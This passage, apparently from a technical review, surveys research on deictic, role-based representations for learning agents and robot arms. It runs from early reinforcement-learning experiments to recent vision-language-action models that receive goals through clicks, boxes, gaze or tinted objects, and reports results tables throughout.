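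McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated four-lane highway. The program steers a car among faster and slower trucks but doesn't control the car's speed. It can look ahead in the left, centre or right lane, look backwards, or move into the lane it is looking at. This last action is deictic because the-lane-I'm-looking-at depends on where the program is looking. The program loses 10 points for scraping past a slow truck and 1 point whenever a fast truck behind it is honking, and gains 0.1 points otherwise.

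The highway task has over 21,000 states, and the program sometimes has to remember three steps. U-Tree used 143 internal states and drove better than rules an expert had written in two hours. This is good evidence that a deictic learner with selective memory can handle a noisy task. But McCallum didn't test a program that named each truck, so the result doesn't show whether roles helped.

### Two deictic learners and one with names

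Finney and colleagues made that comparison with a task in which an agent has to pick up a green block. They described it in a conference paper and a longer report, *Learning with Deictic Representation* (2002). In the smaller world, a red block covers the green one, and three immovable blocks form the table. The larger world adds a blue block that is irrelevant to the task.

The three learners receive different descriptions:

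- **Focused deictic:** the colour of the block the agent is looking at, whether that block is in its hand, and whether a second marker is on the block above, below, to the left or to the right.
- **Wide deictic:** the colour of both marked blocks, whether each is in the hand, and how the markers are placed relative to each other.
- **Named blocks:** for every block, its colour, its position along the table and the name of the block under it.

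Each learner also receives two general signals, for whether its hand is full and whether the trial has begun. The focused learner can therefore make 4 × 2 × 2⁴ × 2² = 512 different observations: four colours, in the hand or not, four neighbouring places with or without the marker, and the two general signals. This number doesn't depend on how many blocks there are.

| | Smaller world | Larger world |
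|---|---|---|
| Arrangements of the blocks | 12 | 60 |
| States, counting marker positions | 1,200 | 8,640 |
| States, counting ways to name the blocks | 5,760 | 172,800 |
| Observations, focused deictic | 512 | 512 |
| Observations, wide deictic | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Observations, named blocks | About 10 billion | About 3 trillion |

Many of the observations in the last row could never occur, but a learner that stored a separate value for each observation would still need space for them all. Finney and colleagues also shuffled the names whenever a trial restarted, so the green block might be block 2 in one trial and block 4 in the next. The named-block learner therefore had to learn what to do under every assignment of names.

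They trained each learner with two algorithms. One used a separate neural network to estimate each action's Q-value from the current observation and a fixed number of earlier observations and actions. The other was a modified version of Chapman and Kaelbling's earlier G algorithm, which grows a tree much like U-Tree's. The agents gained 5 points for picking up the green block, and lost 0.2 for an action that failed and 0.1 for any other step. After every 200 training actions, the experimenters froze the agent's learning and scored its performance over 100 more actions. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the best performance possible with the actions available to that agent.

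Finney and colleagues expected the deictic learners to do better, especially in the larger world, where their number of observations stayed the same. With neural networks, however, the named-block learner did best, and the deictic learners fell further behind when the blue block was added. With trees, the deictic learners improved quickly at first but never learned the task as well as the named-block learner had with neural networks. The named-block learner made no progress with trees.

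### How the agents lost their place

Exploration was part of the problem. All the agents chose a random action one time in ten to discover better ones. For a deictic agent, a random action often moves the focus, so its next pick-up applies to a different block. The agent's current observation doesn't include the location of the focus.

To measure this effect, Finney and colleagues let agents act at random and counted the steps they took to pick up the green block, averaged over 10,000 trials. As they added blue blocks, the deictic agent's time grew far faster than the named-block agent's. They then checked two simpler explanations. The deictic agent needs a longer sequence of actions, so they gave the named-block agent a longer task, with two red blocks to remove. Its time grew somewhat faster than before, but still much more slowly than the deictic agent's. The deictic agent also has more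 actions to choose from, but removing two of them hardly helped.

Once the deictic agent is looking at the red block, only one of its 12 actions, picking the block up, brings it closer to the goal. If it chooses at random, it has about an 8% chance of making progress and about a 48% chance of being set back. At the start, a random action gives the named-block agent a 13% chance of making progress and no chance of being set back.

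In the longer report, Finney and colleagues assumed that the agent could always use its history to resolve ambiguities left by missing information. They concluded in the later conference paper that this was false. If the agent looks at the table and then at something red, neither observation reveals whether the red block is still on top of the green one. The agent can look back and forth between the two any number of times, so an earlier, more informative observation can fall outside a history window of any fixed length.

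Finney and colleagues used a small maze to illustrate a further problem with the trees. An agent that senses only the walls around it can't tell cell 3 from cell 7. At one stage of learning, its policy usually brings it into cell 3 by an eastward move and into cell 7 by a move south or west. Its last action therefore predicts where it is, and the tree adds a branch for that action. This branch is useful only while the agent follows the same policy. The larger tree also allows a more complicated policy, whose value takes more branches to represent. When the experimenters held the policy fixed, the trees grew few or no unnecessary branches.

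Some branches were duplicates. An agent that looked at the green block and then up is in the same situation as one that looked at the green block, then down, up and up again. The tree can store these histories separately, and the agent then has to learn the same thing twice. To save memory, the experimenters limited the trees to 10,000 nodes, and learning stopped at that limit.

Memory and behaviour thus depend on each other. The agent has to tell situations apart to find a good policy, but its memories are informative only if it has been looking in sensible places. Whitehead and Ballard found the same circularity in choosing where to look, and adding a history of observations didn't remove it.

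### A more forgiving way to pick up a block

The experimenters then changed the pick-up action so that the agent takes the top block from whatever stack it is looking at, even if its focus is further down. They also removed the two actions that moved the marker to the focus and the focus to the marker. The time a random deictic agent needed to reach the goal now grew at about the same rate as the named-block agent's. With neural networks, the deictic agents learned about as fast as the named-block agent in the smaller world and slightly faster in the larger one.

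The new action makes possible a simple policy that requires no memory. The agent looks at the green block and picks up the top block in its stack. If that block isn't the green one, the agent looks at the table and puts the block down. None of the agents learned the best possible policy, but this simple one removed most of the gap.

Finney and colleagues found the remedy unsatisfying because it worked by making the actions depend less on the focus of attention, which had attracted them to deictic representation. They had wanted a set of actions to suit any task with blocks, and the new set was less flexible.

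The change is still largely consistent with Agre's theory, though. The-block-I'm-looking-at is indexical but carries little information about the task. The-top-block-of-the-stack-I'm-looking-at comes closer to a functional role, since that is the block to remove next. Agre and Chapman had chosen Pengi's entities for one game after studying it closely. The experiment suggests that roles can be about as good as names for learning if a designer fits them to the task, and that general-purpose roles can be worse.

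The comparison doesn't test how easily a robot could connect either description to a camera. The simulator gave the named-block learner the correct name and position of every block at every step, sparing it the work that roles are supposed to avoid. Finney and colleagues had expected the deictic learners to overtake the named-block learner once there were enough blocks, but they trained the learners only in two small worlds, with two or three movable blocks.

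### Rules that apply to exactly one object

Finney and colleagues suggested replacing the fixed list of observations with relations between objects, possibly using deictic expressions to refer to the objects. Kaelbling, who had also worked on the 2002 comparison, developed this idea with Pasula and Zettlemoyer in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*. Their program learns rules about what actions do rather than how much reward they bring, so a planner can use the same rules for a new goal.

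The setting is a three-dimensional simulation in which stacks topple and the gripper often fails. Each deictic reference in a rule must pick out exactly one object. The reference starts from the object mentioned in the action rather than from the agent's gaze, so a stray shift in gaze can't change which block the rule is about. This avoids the main cause of trouble in the 2002 work.

The program can still use names, but they may be arbitrary. For example, the perceptual system might call two blocks c001 and c002. Pasula and colleagues found that, with such labels, they had to design learning algorithms that ignored the identity of objects more thoroughly, which could improve the rules.

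They also assumed that the agent always receives a complete and correct description of the scene, which they called "ultimately indefensible". Without such a description, the uniqueness test can fail. If a second red block is hidden behind a box, a robot counts one red block and applies the rule for "the red block on the table", although the description is ambiguous. *Learning structured transition models for multi-object manipulation* (Xia, Wang and Kaelbling, 2018) later combined deictic references with neural networks. The references select the relevant objects, and a network predicts how they will move. The test task was pushing objects in simulated stacks.

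### Learning which object fills a role

Pengi's designers wrote the rules that put a marker on the right bee, whereas in *Deictic Option Schemas*, Ravindran, Barto and Mathew had an agent learn where to put its pointers. Mathew (2007) describes the method in detail in *Automated Spatio-Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*.

The agent has to take a diamond from a room with eight other robots and get out. A "delayer" chases the agent and delays it. A "retriever" wanders until the agent has the diamond, then chases the agent and puts the diamond back if it catches the agent. Harmless robots only get in the way. The agent can't tell by looking which robot has which role, but it has already practised in a simpler room with one delayer and one retriever. To reuse what it learned there, it has to find out which robots fill these two roles.

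It starts with a weight for each candidate and updates the weights after every move:

new weight of candidate i = pᵢ × old weight of candidate i / K.

Here pᵢ is the probability that the delayer in the practice room would have moved as candidate i just did, and K is the constant that makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose two candidates start with equal weights. One steps towards the agent, which a delayer would do with probability 0.7, and the other makes a move that a delayer would make with probability 0.1. The weights become 0.875 and 0.125, and after a second pair of moves with the same probabilities they become 0.98 and 0.02. The algorithm keeps pᵢ at or above a set minimum because no robot in the new room behaves exactly like the ones in the practice room.

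On average, the agent with separate pointers identified the delayer after 52 updates and the retriever after about 3,050. The retriever took longer partly because the evidence about it was inconsistent until the agent knew which robot was the delayer. Another agent treated the 64 combinations of two pointers as unrelated possibilities and found the right one after about 2,007 updates. The two agents needed similar numbers of steps to complete the task, but a run took about four hours of computing time for the first agent and 14 hours for the second.

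Mathew argued that this design could avoid some of the problems that Finney and colleagues found. Each part of a task needs only a few pointers, so the agent is less likely to lose its place. A higher level also keeps a record of the overall task that doesn't depend on the pointers. In the same way, a person may use pointers to reach for various containers while still knowing that she is making tea.

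The method requires a complete model of the practice room. It also updates every candidate's weight after each move, so a robot with one movable camera would have to look at all eight robots before and after moving. The simulator gives each robot's position its own place in the list of observations, which amounts to giving the robots eight names. The experiment shows how an agent can learn which named object fills a role, but the agent doesn't have to keep track of which name belongs to which robot.

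### Agent-centred rules and numbered places

An agent-centred description may also be easier to reuse in a new setting. In *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning*, James, Rosman and Konidaris (2019) use the example of a robot moving around a building to explain this advantage and its limit. The robot can go clockwise or anticlockwise between junctions, outward along a corridor, or back inward. From its nearby surroundings, it learns to recognize three kinds of place, which can be called window junctions, wall junctions and dead ends.

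Some of its rules work without a map. For example, going outward from either kind of junction leads to a dead end. But going inward from a dead end seems random in the robot's records, leading to a window junction half the time and a wall junction the other half. The result actually depends on which corridor the robot is in, but all the dead ends look the same to it.

The same limitation affects goals. If the goal is to reach one particular dead end, a robot at a dead end can't tell from its surroundings whether it has arrived. James and colleagues therefore number the places in each building, so the symbol becomes dead-end(X), where X is the place's number. The general rules carry over to a new building, and the robot learns only how the numbered places are connected there, such as that going anticlockwise from place 5 leads to place 2. James and colleagues proved that the agent-centred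 symbols, the numbers and a definition of the goal in terms of the actual setting are together enough to calculate the probability that a plan can be carried out.

They measured the benefit in two simulated games with ten layouts each. In one, the agent turns a rod and slides it past obstacles. It needed about 600 samples to learn a sufficiently accurate model of the first layout, but about 330 for a new layout after two others. In the other game, a treasure hunt with ladders, keys and levers, the number fell from about 1,600 to 900 after four layouts and 700 after seven. An agent that learned each layout from scratch, in terms of coordinates, did not need fewer samples for later layouts.

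This is the clearest experimental support for Agre's claim that what an agent learns about roles transfers without extra work. It also limits the claim, because the numbers are in effect names for places, and the agent must relearn them in every new setting. They are needed for a goal about one particular place, but not for a goal about a kind of place, such as "reach a dead end".

### Memory tests for current robots

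Researchers now usually let a neural network learn what to remember instead of choosing distinctions with a statistical test. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next, updating them each time. A transformer can keep past observations and learn which to use. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) introduced MIKASA-Robo, a set of 32 simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to remember something it can no longer see.

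In the simplest shell game, the robot sees a ball in one of three places for five time steps. Mugs then cover all three places, and the robot has to touch the mug that hides the ball. The mugs don't change places, so the robot only has to remember which of the three positions held the ball. The simulator records the answer as a mug number, but a robot can succeed with the role the-mug-where-I-saw-the-ball. In another task, the robot sees a coloured cube, which then disappears, and has to pick out the cube of the same colour from three, five or nine cubes.

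Cherepanov and colleagues first showed that the tasks are physically possible: a network without memory could learn to succeed every time if it received the full state of the simulation, including the hidden facts. They then gave the learners only camera images and the positions of the arm's joints. With frequent rewards for partial progress, a recurrent network (an LSTM) did better than a network without memory on the colour task when there were three colours, but both almost never succeeded with five or nine. When the reward came only at the end, neither could solve even the three-colour version.

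The researchers also trained five programs, two of them transformers with memory, on 1,000 successful examples of each task. None solved most of the tasks, and none solved those that required remembering several items or a sequence.

Vision-language-action models, which had learned from large collections of robot data, did little better. Each received 250 examples per task. The table gives success rates over 100 trials, next to the rate for a robot that touches one object at random.

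| Model | Ball under one of 3 mugs | Colour among 3 | Colour among 5 | Colour among 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| Octo | 46% | 45% | 17% | 11% |
| OpenVLA, 4 movements at a time | 12% | 21% | 9% | 8% |
| OpenVLA, 8 movements at a time | 47% | 59% | 16% | 6% |
| SpatialVLA | 23% | 27% | 17% | 11% |
| π₀ | 33% | 35% | 22% | 15% |

Octo uses its last ten observations, which may explain why it beats chance on the two easiest tasks. OpenVLA doesn't use past observations. Cherepanov and colleagues think OpenVLA did better when it produced eight movements at a time instead of four because it could plan most of the reach while the ball or cube was still visible. With four, it often started correctly and then went wrong. A robot that commits to a movement early doesn't need to remember its target, but this helps only if it can act almost immediately.

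A newer model, π₀.₅, showed a similar pattern in tests on a physical arm. The arm was reliable when everything stayed in view, less reliable when objects moved in plain sight, and failed when it had to remember something that was out of view for a long time. The researchers concluded that the main limitation was memory, not noise in the camera or the mechanics of the arm.

Adding memory to a vision-language-action model can make a large difference. *MemoryVLA* (2025) describes a model that beat the best earlier result on the simple shell game by 41 percentage points. If that earlier result was OpenVLA's 47%, the new model succeeded about 88% of the time. Its average gain across five MIKASA-Robo tasks was much smaller, at 11.8 points. The paper reports the best result from tests run every 1,000 training steps, so a version chosen in advance might have scored somewhat lower.

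It is easier to remember where a stationary mug is than to track one through a shuffle. The strongest evidence that a model can do the harder task is still the success of Ye and colleagues' small recurrent model on videos of shuffled cups. That model only had to answer a question, while a robot also has to keep the cups in view as it moves its arm. None of these tests compares a goal that names the mug with one that gives its role. In the simple shell game, both goals would require the same memory, because the right mug is distinguished only by where the ball was before the mugs covered it.

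## Robot experiments: pointing at the target versus describing it

Roles can also help a physical robot arm learn from camera images. *Deictic Image Mapping* (Platt, Kohler and Gualtieri, 2018) describes an arm that makes each move in two parts. A motion planner brings the hand to a chosen position and angle, and then the gripper opens or closes. The robot identifies each move by the image patch around the place where the hand would end up. Two holes that look alike from that position give the same patch, so what the robot learns about putting a peg into one also applies to the other. If it identified moves by their coordinates, it would have to learn again for a hole somewhere else.

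The robot estimates the value of each possible move as

Q(h, crop(I, a), e).

I is the image of the table, a is the position and angle the hand would move to, and crop(I, a) is the patch centred on a and turned to match its angle. The letter e stands for opening or closing the gripper, and h records the gripper's state and the patches from the last few moves. The robot compares the values of all the moves and makes the best one. In a simulated task of lining up two blocks, it had 26,912 possible moves (a grid of 29 × 29 positions, 16 angles, and picking or placing).

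That task had eight training stages of increasing difficulty. The learner that used image patches completed them all, while the average reward of one that used coordinates had fallen to almost zero by the fourth. The first learner also had a better method of choosing which past moves to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the patches. Platt and colleagues then trained the system in simulation and tested it on a real arm in five tasks, with at least 50 trials each. It succeeded in 94% of trials at putting three cubes in a row, 90% at stacking three cubes, 84% at stacking four, and 80% at balancing one long block on another. It also dropped a cube into a mug that wasn't in its training in 94% of trials.

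The best policy in terms of patches is provably also the best policy for the original task if the patch contains everything that affects the gripper's state after the move, and the reward depends only on the patches and the gripper. The second condition excludes a goal about BLOCK-43 if another block looks the same. The real arm's sensor measured only depth, so it also couldn't have told a green cube from a red one. A patch leaves out the rest of the table, which is a problem when something further away affects what the robot should do.

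### Instructions that have little effect

Platt's robot learned its goals from rewards during training. People now usually give a vision-language-action model its goal in words, but the words can have surprisingly little effect. In a test reported in *LangForce* (2026), a model trained on camera images alone succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that also received instructions. The scenes were so similar to those in training that the images were nearly always enough to identify the task.

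In a familiar scene, a robot may do the usual task even when a person asks for a different one. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces a set of tests pairing familiar simulated scenes with new instructions that the robot could carry out. The models tended to repeat well-practised movements and pick up objects that appeared often in training.

A word can also trigger a movement without picking out an object. In an example from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the red object was always the lower of two during training. When the experimenters put it on top, the word "red" still made the robot move down. In another failure, the robot took the top object whatever colour the instruction mentioned. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a similar shortcut, in which the instruction selects a familiar path or location and the camera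 image only adjusts the movement. It adds that researchers may be able to read an object's identity or location from a network's internal signals even if the network doesn't use that information to guide the arm.

A goal can contain a clear description that has no connection to what the robot does. This failure of grounding affects "the red block" as much as BLOCK-43. One remedy is for the person to point at the target.

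### Clicking on the target in simulation

In DeicticVLA, a segmentation program turns the user's click on an object into a mask that marks the object's pixels. The user can give the robot words alone, words with a click ("pick up this block"), or a click alone. When the user only clicks, the text is always "follow visual instruction", so the mask has to specify the whole task.

Yanagida and colleagues compared four ways of giving the mask to the same neural network. One draws a red box around the object in the camera image, and another fades everything in the image except the object and the robot. The other two leave the image unchanged and supply the mask separately, either before or after the network extracts visual features. The network learned the tasks first from words alone, then from all three kinds of instruction.

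In familiar layouts, all four versions succeeded in about 95% of trials. To test how much of this was due to the click, the researchers removed the mask and left the text unchanged. With the red box, success for click-only instructions fell by 34.0 percentage points, from 96.1% to about 62%. The robot therefore still succeeded in most trials when neither the image nor the text specified the goal.

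They then created layouts that no longer revealed the task. One set rearranged six different objects. Another had eight identical black bowls, compared with two per scene in training, and the robot had to put one of them on a plate. The table shows how many percentage points the mask added to the success rate, first for words with a click and then for a click alone.

| How the network received the mask | Average success in familiar layouts | Gain with rearranged objects | Gain with eight identical bowls |
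|---|---|---|---|
| Red box | 95.6% | 29.2 / 27.8 | 16.0 / 11.1 |
| Faded background | 95.0% | 26.2 / 24.8 | 1.3 / 5.8 |
| Separate mask, added early | 95.4% | 9.1 / 10.0 | 3.1 / 4.4 |
| Separate mask, added late | 94.1% | 29.2 / 25.2 | 0.9 / 1.7 |

The gains with identical bowls are small, although pointing should be most useful there. The simulator supplied perfect masks in these tests, so inaccurate clicks weren't the cause. Even with a correct mask on one bowl, the robot often went to another, especially in the three versions without a box. A mask showing which object the user means can therefore, like words, reach the network without controlling the arm.

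The order of training mattered too. When the network trained on all three kinds of instruction from the start, for the same total number of steps, the red box added only about one point with rearranged objects. When the second half of training left out the word-only examples, the robot's success with word-only instructions fell from over 90% to between 64% and 72%.

### The same policy on a real arm

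For the physical arm, Yanagida and colleagues supplied the mask separately and added it late, mainly because this leaves the camera image unchanged and had worked relatively well with different training methods. They trained one policy on 360 demonstrations of three tasks: picking up one of six coloured blocks, putting a block into one of several identical white bowls, and putting a stuffed toy into a basket. They trained a second policy on words alone. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

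| Task and condition | Trials | Word-only policy | Combined policy: words | Combined: words and click | Combined: click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a block, familiar instructions | 24 | 70.8 | 29.2 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| Pick a block, new combinations of familiar words | 16 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Pick a block, new colours or expressions | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 68.8 | 93.8 |
| Choose a bowl, familiar instructions | 15 | 80.0 | 40.0 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
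| Choose a bowl, counting from the other side | 15 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Choose a bowl, new expressions | 20 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Put away a toy, familiar toys | 40 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Put away a toy, new tablecloth | 40 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Put away a toy, new toys | 24 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Put away a toy, new categories | 12 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 100 | 100 |

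Pointing did clearly better than describing whenever the wording or the toys were new. The difference was largest for toys from new categories, such as a monkey or an onion, where clicks succeeded in all 12 trials and words in two. But 12 trials are too few to show that clicks almost always work, since a robot with a true success rate of 78% would get all 12 right about one time in 20.

In the rows with new wording, a user who clicks never says "the third bowl from the left", because the text is "put the block into this bowl" in every condition. These rows therefore measure what people gain by not having to describe the target, and don't show that a click helps the robot understand a difficult description.

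With familiar block-picking instructions, the word-only policy did best, with 17 successes in 24 trials, against 12 for words with a click and 11 for a click alone. A gap of five or six trials could partly be chance. The combined policy succeeded only 7 times when given the same words alone, and that larger gap is less likely to be chance. Yanagida and colleagues suspect that the second half of training contained too few word-only examples.

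When block-picking failed, the arm tended to grasp whichever block looked large in its wrist camera's image. The blocks and their masks were small in the overhead camera's image, so the click may have had too little influence. Removing the wrist camera didn't solve the problem, because the arm reached inaccurately without it in preliminary trials.

Surprisingly, clicks worked better for unfamiliar targets than for familiar ones. Yanagida and colleagues suggest that the network had memorized links between certain scenes and movements, and that these links competed with the mask in familiar scenes. If so, the memorization that keeps a robot from following verbal instructions can also keep it from following pointing.

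Although the real bowls were identical, the robot chose the right one much more reliably than the gains in simulation would suggest. Much of the difference probably comes from training, since the real demonstrations had varied the number and arrangement of the bowls. The researchers didn't use the arm to test the other three ways of showing the mask, and they didn't measure how often the segmentation program made mistakes or test whether users find clicking easier than describing. Goals about a kind of object, such as "all the red blocks" or "any vegetable", still need words because, as the researchers note, clicks aren't a natural way to express them.

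### The user's pointing and the robot's own roles

DeicticVLA is deictic in the everyday sense of pointing, but it identifies an object by its relation to the user, whereas Pengi uses the object's relation to the agent itself. Which bee is the-bee-I-am-attacking depends on what Pengi is doing, while a clicked bottle is the-bottle-the-user-clicked before the robot has done anything. The user has also done the hardest part of grounding by finding the right bottle in the image. The results are good evidence that pointing helps a robot find its target, but they don't test whether a goal such as ON(the-block-I'm-pushing, TRAY) would be easier to ground than one that refers to the block by name.

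After the click, the mask works more like a name, because the segmentation program follows the object at about 30 images per second and keeps the mask on that individual as it moves. By Liu and Lee's condition for following identical objects, this is fast enough in principle to distinguish two mugs that stay at least 20 cm apart, as long as neither moves faster than 3 metres per second or leaves the camera's view.

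The objects' roles in the task can also get lost on the way to the network. The version on the real arm merges the masks for the object to move and its destination by taking the larger value at each pixel:

M = max(M_target, M_destination).

Swapping the two masks does not change the result. If a user gives instructions by clicks alone, the robot receives the same mask and text for placing cup 1 next to cup 2 as for placing cup 2 next to cup 1. Yanagida's tasks avoid this problem because blocks always go into bowls and toys into baskets, so the network can infer which object to lift.

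A mask needs only one more value to distinguish the object to pick up from the place to put it. In *ACE* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm's mask has the value 127 on the object, 255 on the destination and 0 everywhere else. A language model plans the task. If someone asks for a sum that makes 14, it may choose cubes printed with 9, + and 5 and assign them to three sheets of paper. A separate controller then moves one cube at a time. The value 127 marks the 9 during the first move, the plus sign during the second and the 5 during the third, so it functions much like the term the-cube-I'm-moving. The controller receives only the mask and the positions of the arm's joints, not the cube's name, its printed symbol or the camera image.

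This is closer to Agre's idea than a click is. A controller given only the mask grasped the right cube in 18 of 20 trials, while one also given the camera image did so in 6. The test included cubes with new colours and patterns, and the extra visual detail evidently hurt performance. The mask-only controller had trained on about an hour of general pick-and-place movements. With the language model's help, it completed 14 of 20 sums and 16 of 20 tasks that involved sorting cubes by a rule. Three other learning systems, trained on about an hour of complete demonstrations, completed none. They had no language model to work out the sums, so roles can't explain the whole difference.

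The controller can work with roles because another part of the system tracks which cube is which. A cube sometimes turned over as the arm moved it, hiding its number, and the language model could no longer determine from the image whether the step was finished. Lei and colleagues therefore store each object's name and earlier appearance. Without this record and the stored conversation, the robot completed three fewer sums and two fewer sorting tasks.

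### A box on the first image

Pointing does not require a tracker. *Point What You Mean* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Point-VLA, which draws a box around the target only in the first image from an overhead camera. At every step, the network receives this marked image, the current images and a short text such as "pick up". The network must itself identify the boxed object in the current images.

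In six real tasks, Point-VLA succeeded in 92.5% of trials on average, compared with 32.4% for a model given detailed verbal instructions. When the target was one of eight identical bottles, the success rates were 94.3% and 43.3%. When it was a particular egg in a tray, they were 86.7% and 10.0%. General image-and-text models could find the bottle about 70% of the time and the egg about 60% from the verbal descriptions alone, so much of the difficulty lay in connecting a description to the arm's movements.

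Yu and colleagues also supplied the corners of the box as numbers in the text. The numbers contain the same information as the drawn box, but success at picking the egg fell to 70%. When they moved the tray by up to 10 cm during the trial, success fell to 37%, compared with 80% for the drawn box. The network with the drawn box had learned to find the egg by its place in the tray because the training images shifted the scene and the box together by random amounts. Without these shifts, success with the moving tray was 20%.

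Point-VLA's results with eight identical bottles look much better than DeicticVLA's with eight identical bowls, but the two tests differ. Yu and colleagues used a newer base model and collected about two hours of demonstrations for each test scene, whereas DeicticVLA's simulated robot had not been trained on scenes with eight bowls. With the older π₀, which Yanagida and colleagues used, Point-VLA's success rate with the bottles was 63.3%.

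The box on the first image identifies the target by where it stood when the task began. If somebody moves the whole tray of eggs, the robot can still find the marked place relative to the other eggs. But if somebody swaps two identical bottles, the first image no longer shows which is which, and the robot will probably take the bottle now standing in the marked place. A tracker could follow the original bottle through the swap. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that marking only the first image can limit performance when the target moves or the camera's view changes a lot.

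### Pointing with the eyes or a finger

People usually point with a finger rather than by drawing a box. *GIVE* (2026) describes a robot that detects a person's hand in its camera image, extends a line from the index finger into the workspace, and draws this line on the image given to the network. The line shows only a direction, so if it passes over two cups, the network still has to choose between them.

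In *Gaze2Act*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) use eye-tracking glasses instead. The user looks at an object and says a keyword. Software finds the object's outline in the glasses' view, searches the robot's view for the object with the most similar visual features, and outlines it for the network. A tracker then follows the object until the user says the keyword again, so the user can look away while the robot works.

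In ten tasks that required choosing the right object, with 50 trials each, a humanoid robot succeeded in 89.0% of trials with gaze and 24.2% with words alone. Two other systems, which turned the words into masks, succeeded in 44.6% and 46.4%. The researchers gave these systems the most specific description they could, such as "the red patterned cup with white lid". A robot that can't use such a description benefits from gaze.

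Two identical cups would be harder. The software matches the user's view to the robot's by appearance, so it has the same difficulty as a search based on photographs of the owner's mug. The user may be looking at one particular cup, but the software can fail to identify the same cup in the robot's camera image. Clicking on the robot's own image avoids this problem because the user selects the object directly in the robot's view.

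Zuo and colleagues also tested what happens if the user selects a different object after the arm has started moving. This rebinds the role the-object-the-user-last-selected to the new object. The robot completed the task with the new object in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 4 and 5 for the two systems that made masks from words. The label was easy to change, but the policy often failed to redirect a movement that was already under way.

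The keyword helps separate a choice from a casual glance, since people also look at things they don't want the robot to touch. The system can still mistake a glance for a choice, because the user's eyes may have drifted by the time they speak. Zuo and colleagues list this among the system's limitations.

### One owner's cup

Pointing works only if the person is present and can see the object. Someone who asks for "my cup" from another room needs a robot that can find the cup by itself. Lee and colleagues' system does this with photographs, and their further tests show how much each part of the system contributes.

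On one simulated robot, the full method, which tints the target object red and changes the instruction to name that colour, succeeded in 83.5% of trials. Success fell to 5.2% with the tint alone and 18.8% with the new instruction alone. The network had never learned what a tint on an object means, but it could already pick up red objects. Lee and colleagues also tried other markers, including a box, which succeeded in only 47.2% of trials. Boxes worked much better in DeicticVLA and Point-VLA, probably because those networks had been trained with them, whereas this one was not retrained.

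A specially trained word for each object had worked much less well. In a separate test on single images, the image-and-text model recognized the object from this word over 95% of the time. But when the robot used the word, its network's attention often drifted to similar-looking objects as the arm and camera moved.

The tracker has to keep the tint in place when the arm blocks the camera's view. On one simulated robot, it found the right object again in 95.5% of trials after four seconds out of sight, but in only 65.5% after eight seconds. Success at the whole task fell from 62.7% with no interruption to 58.5% after four seconds and 35.8% after eight. On the other simulated robot, using one photograph instead of five also lowered success, from 83.5% to 61.9%.

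Tints can also distinguish objects with different roles. For "put my pouch near my vase", the system colours the pouch red and the vase blue, and rewrites the instruction as "put the red pouch near the blue vase". The wording indicates which object to move. A real robot arm succeeded in 68 of 100 trials across five such instructions.

One small test used requests that refer to an object by its role in an earlier activity, such as "the one I used earlier". A language model received the request and the system's stored information about the user's objects, and it picked the intended object in 94.7% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the task. The robot's success rate was at most 3.8 percentage points lower than when the user said "my cup". The "I" in these requests is the user, and the system looks up which object had the role once, before the arm moves, then follows that individual object.
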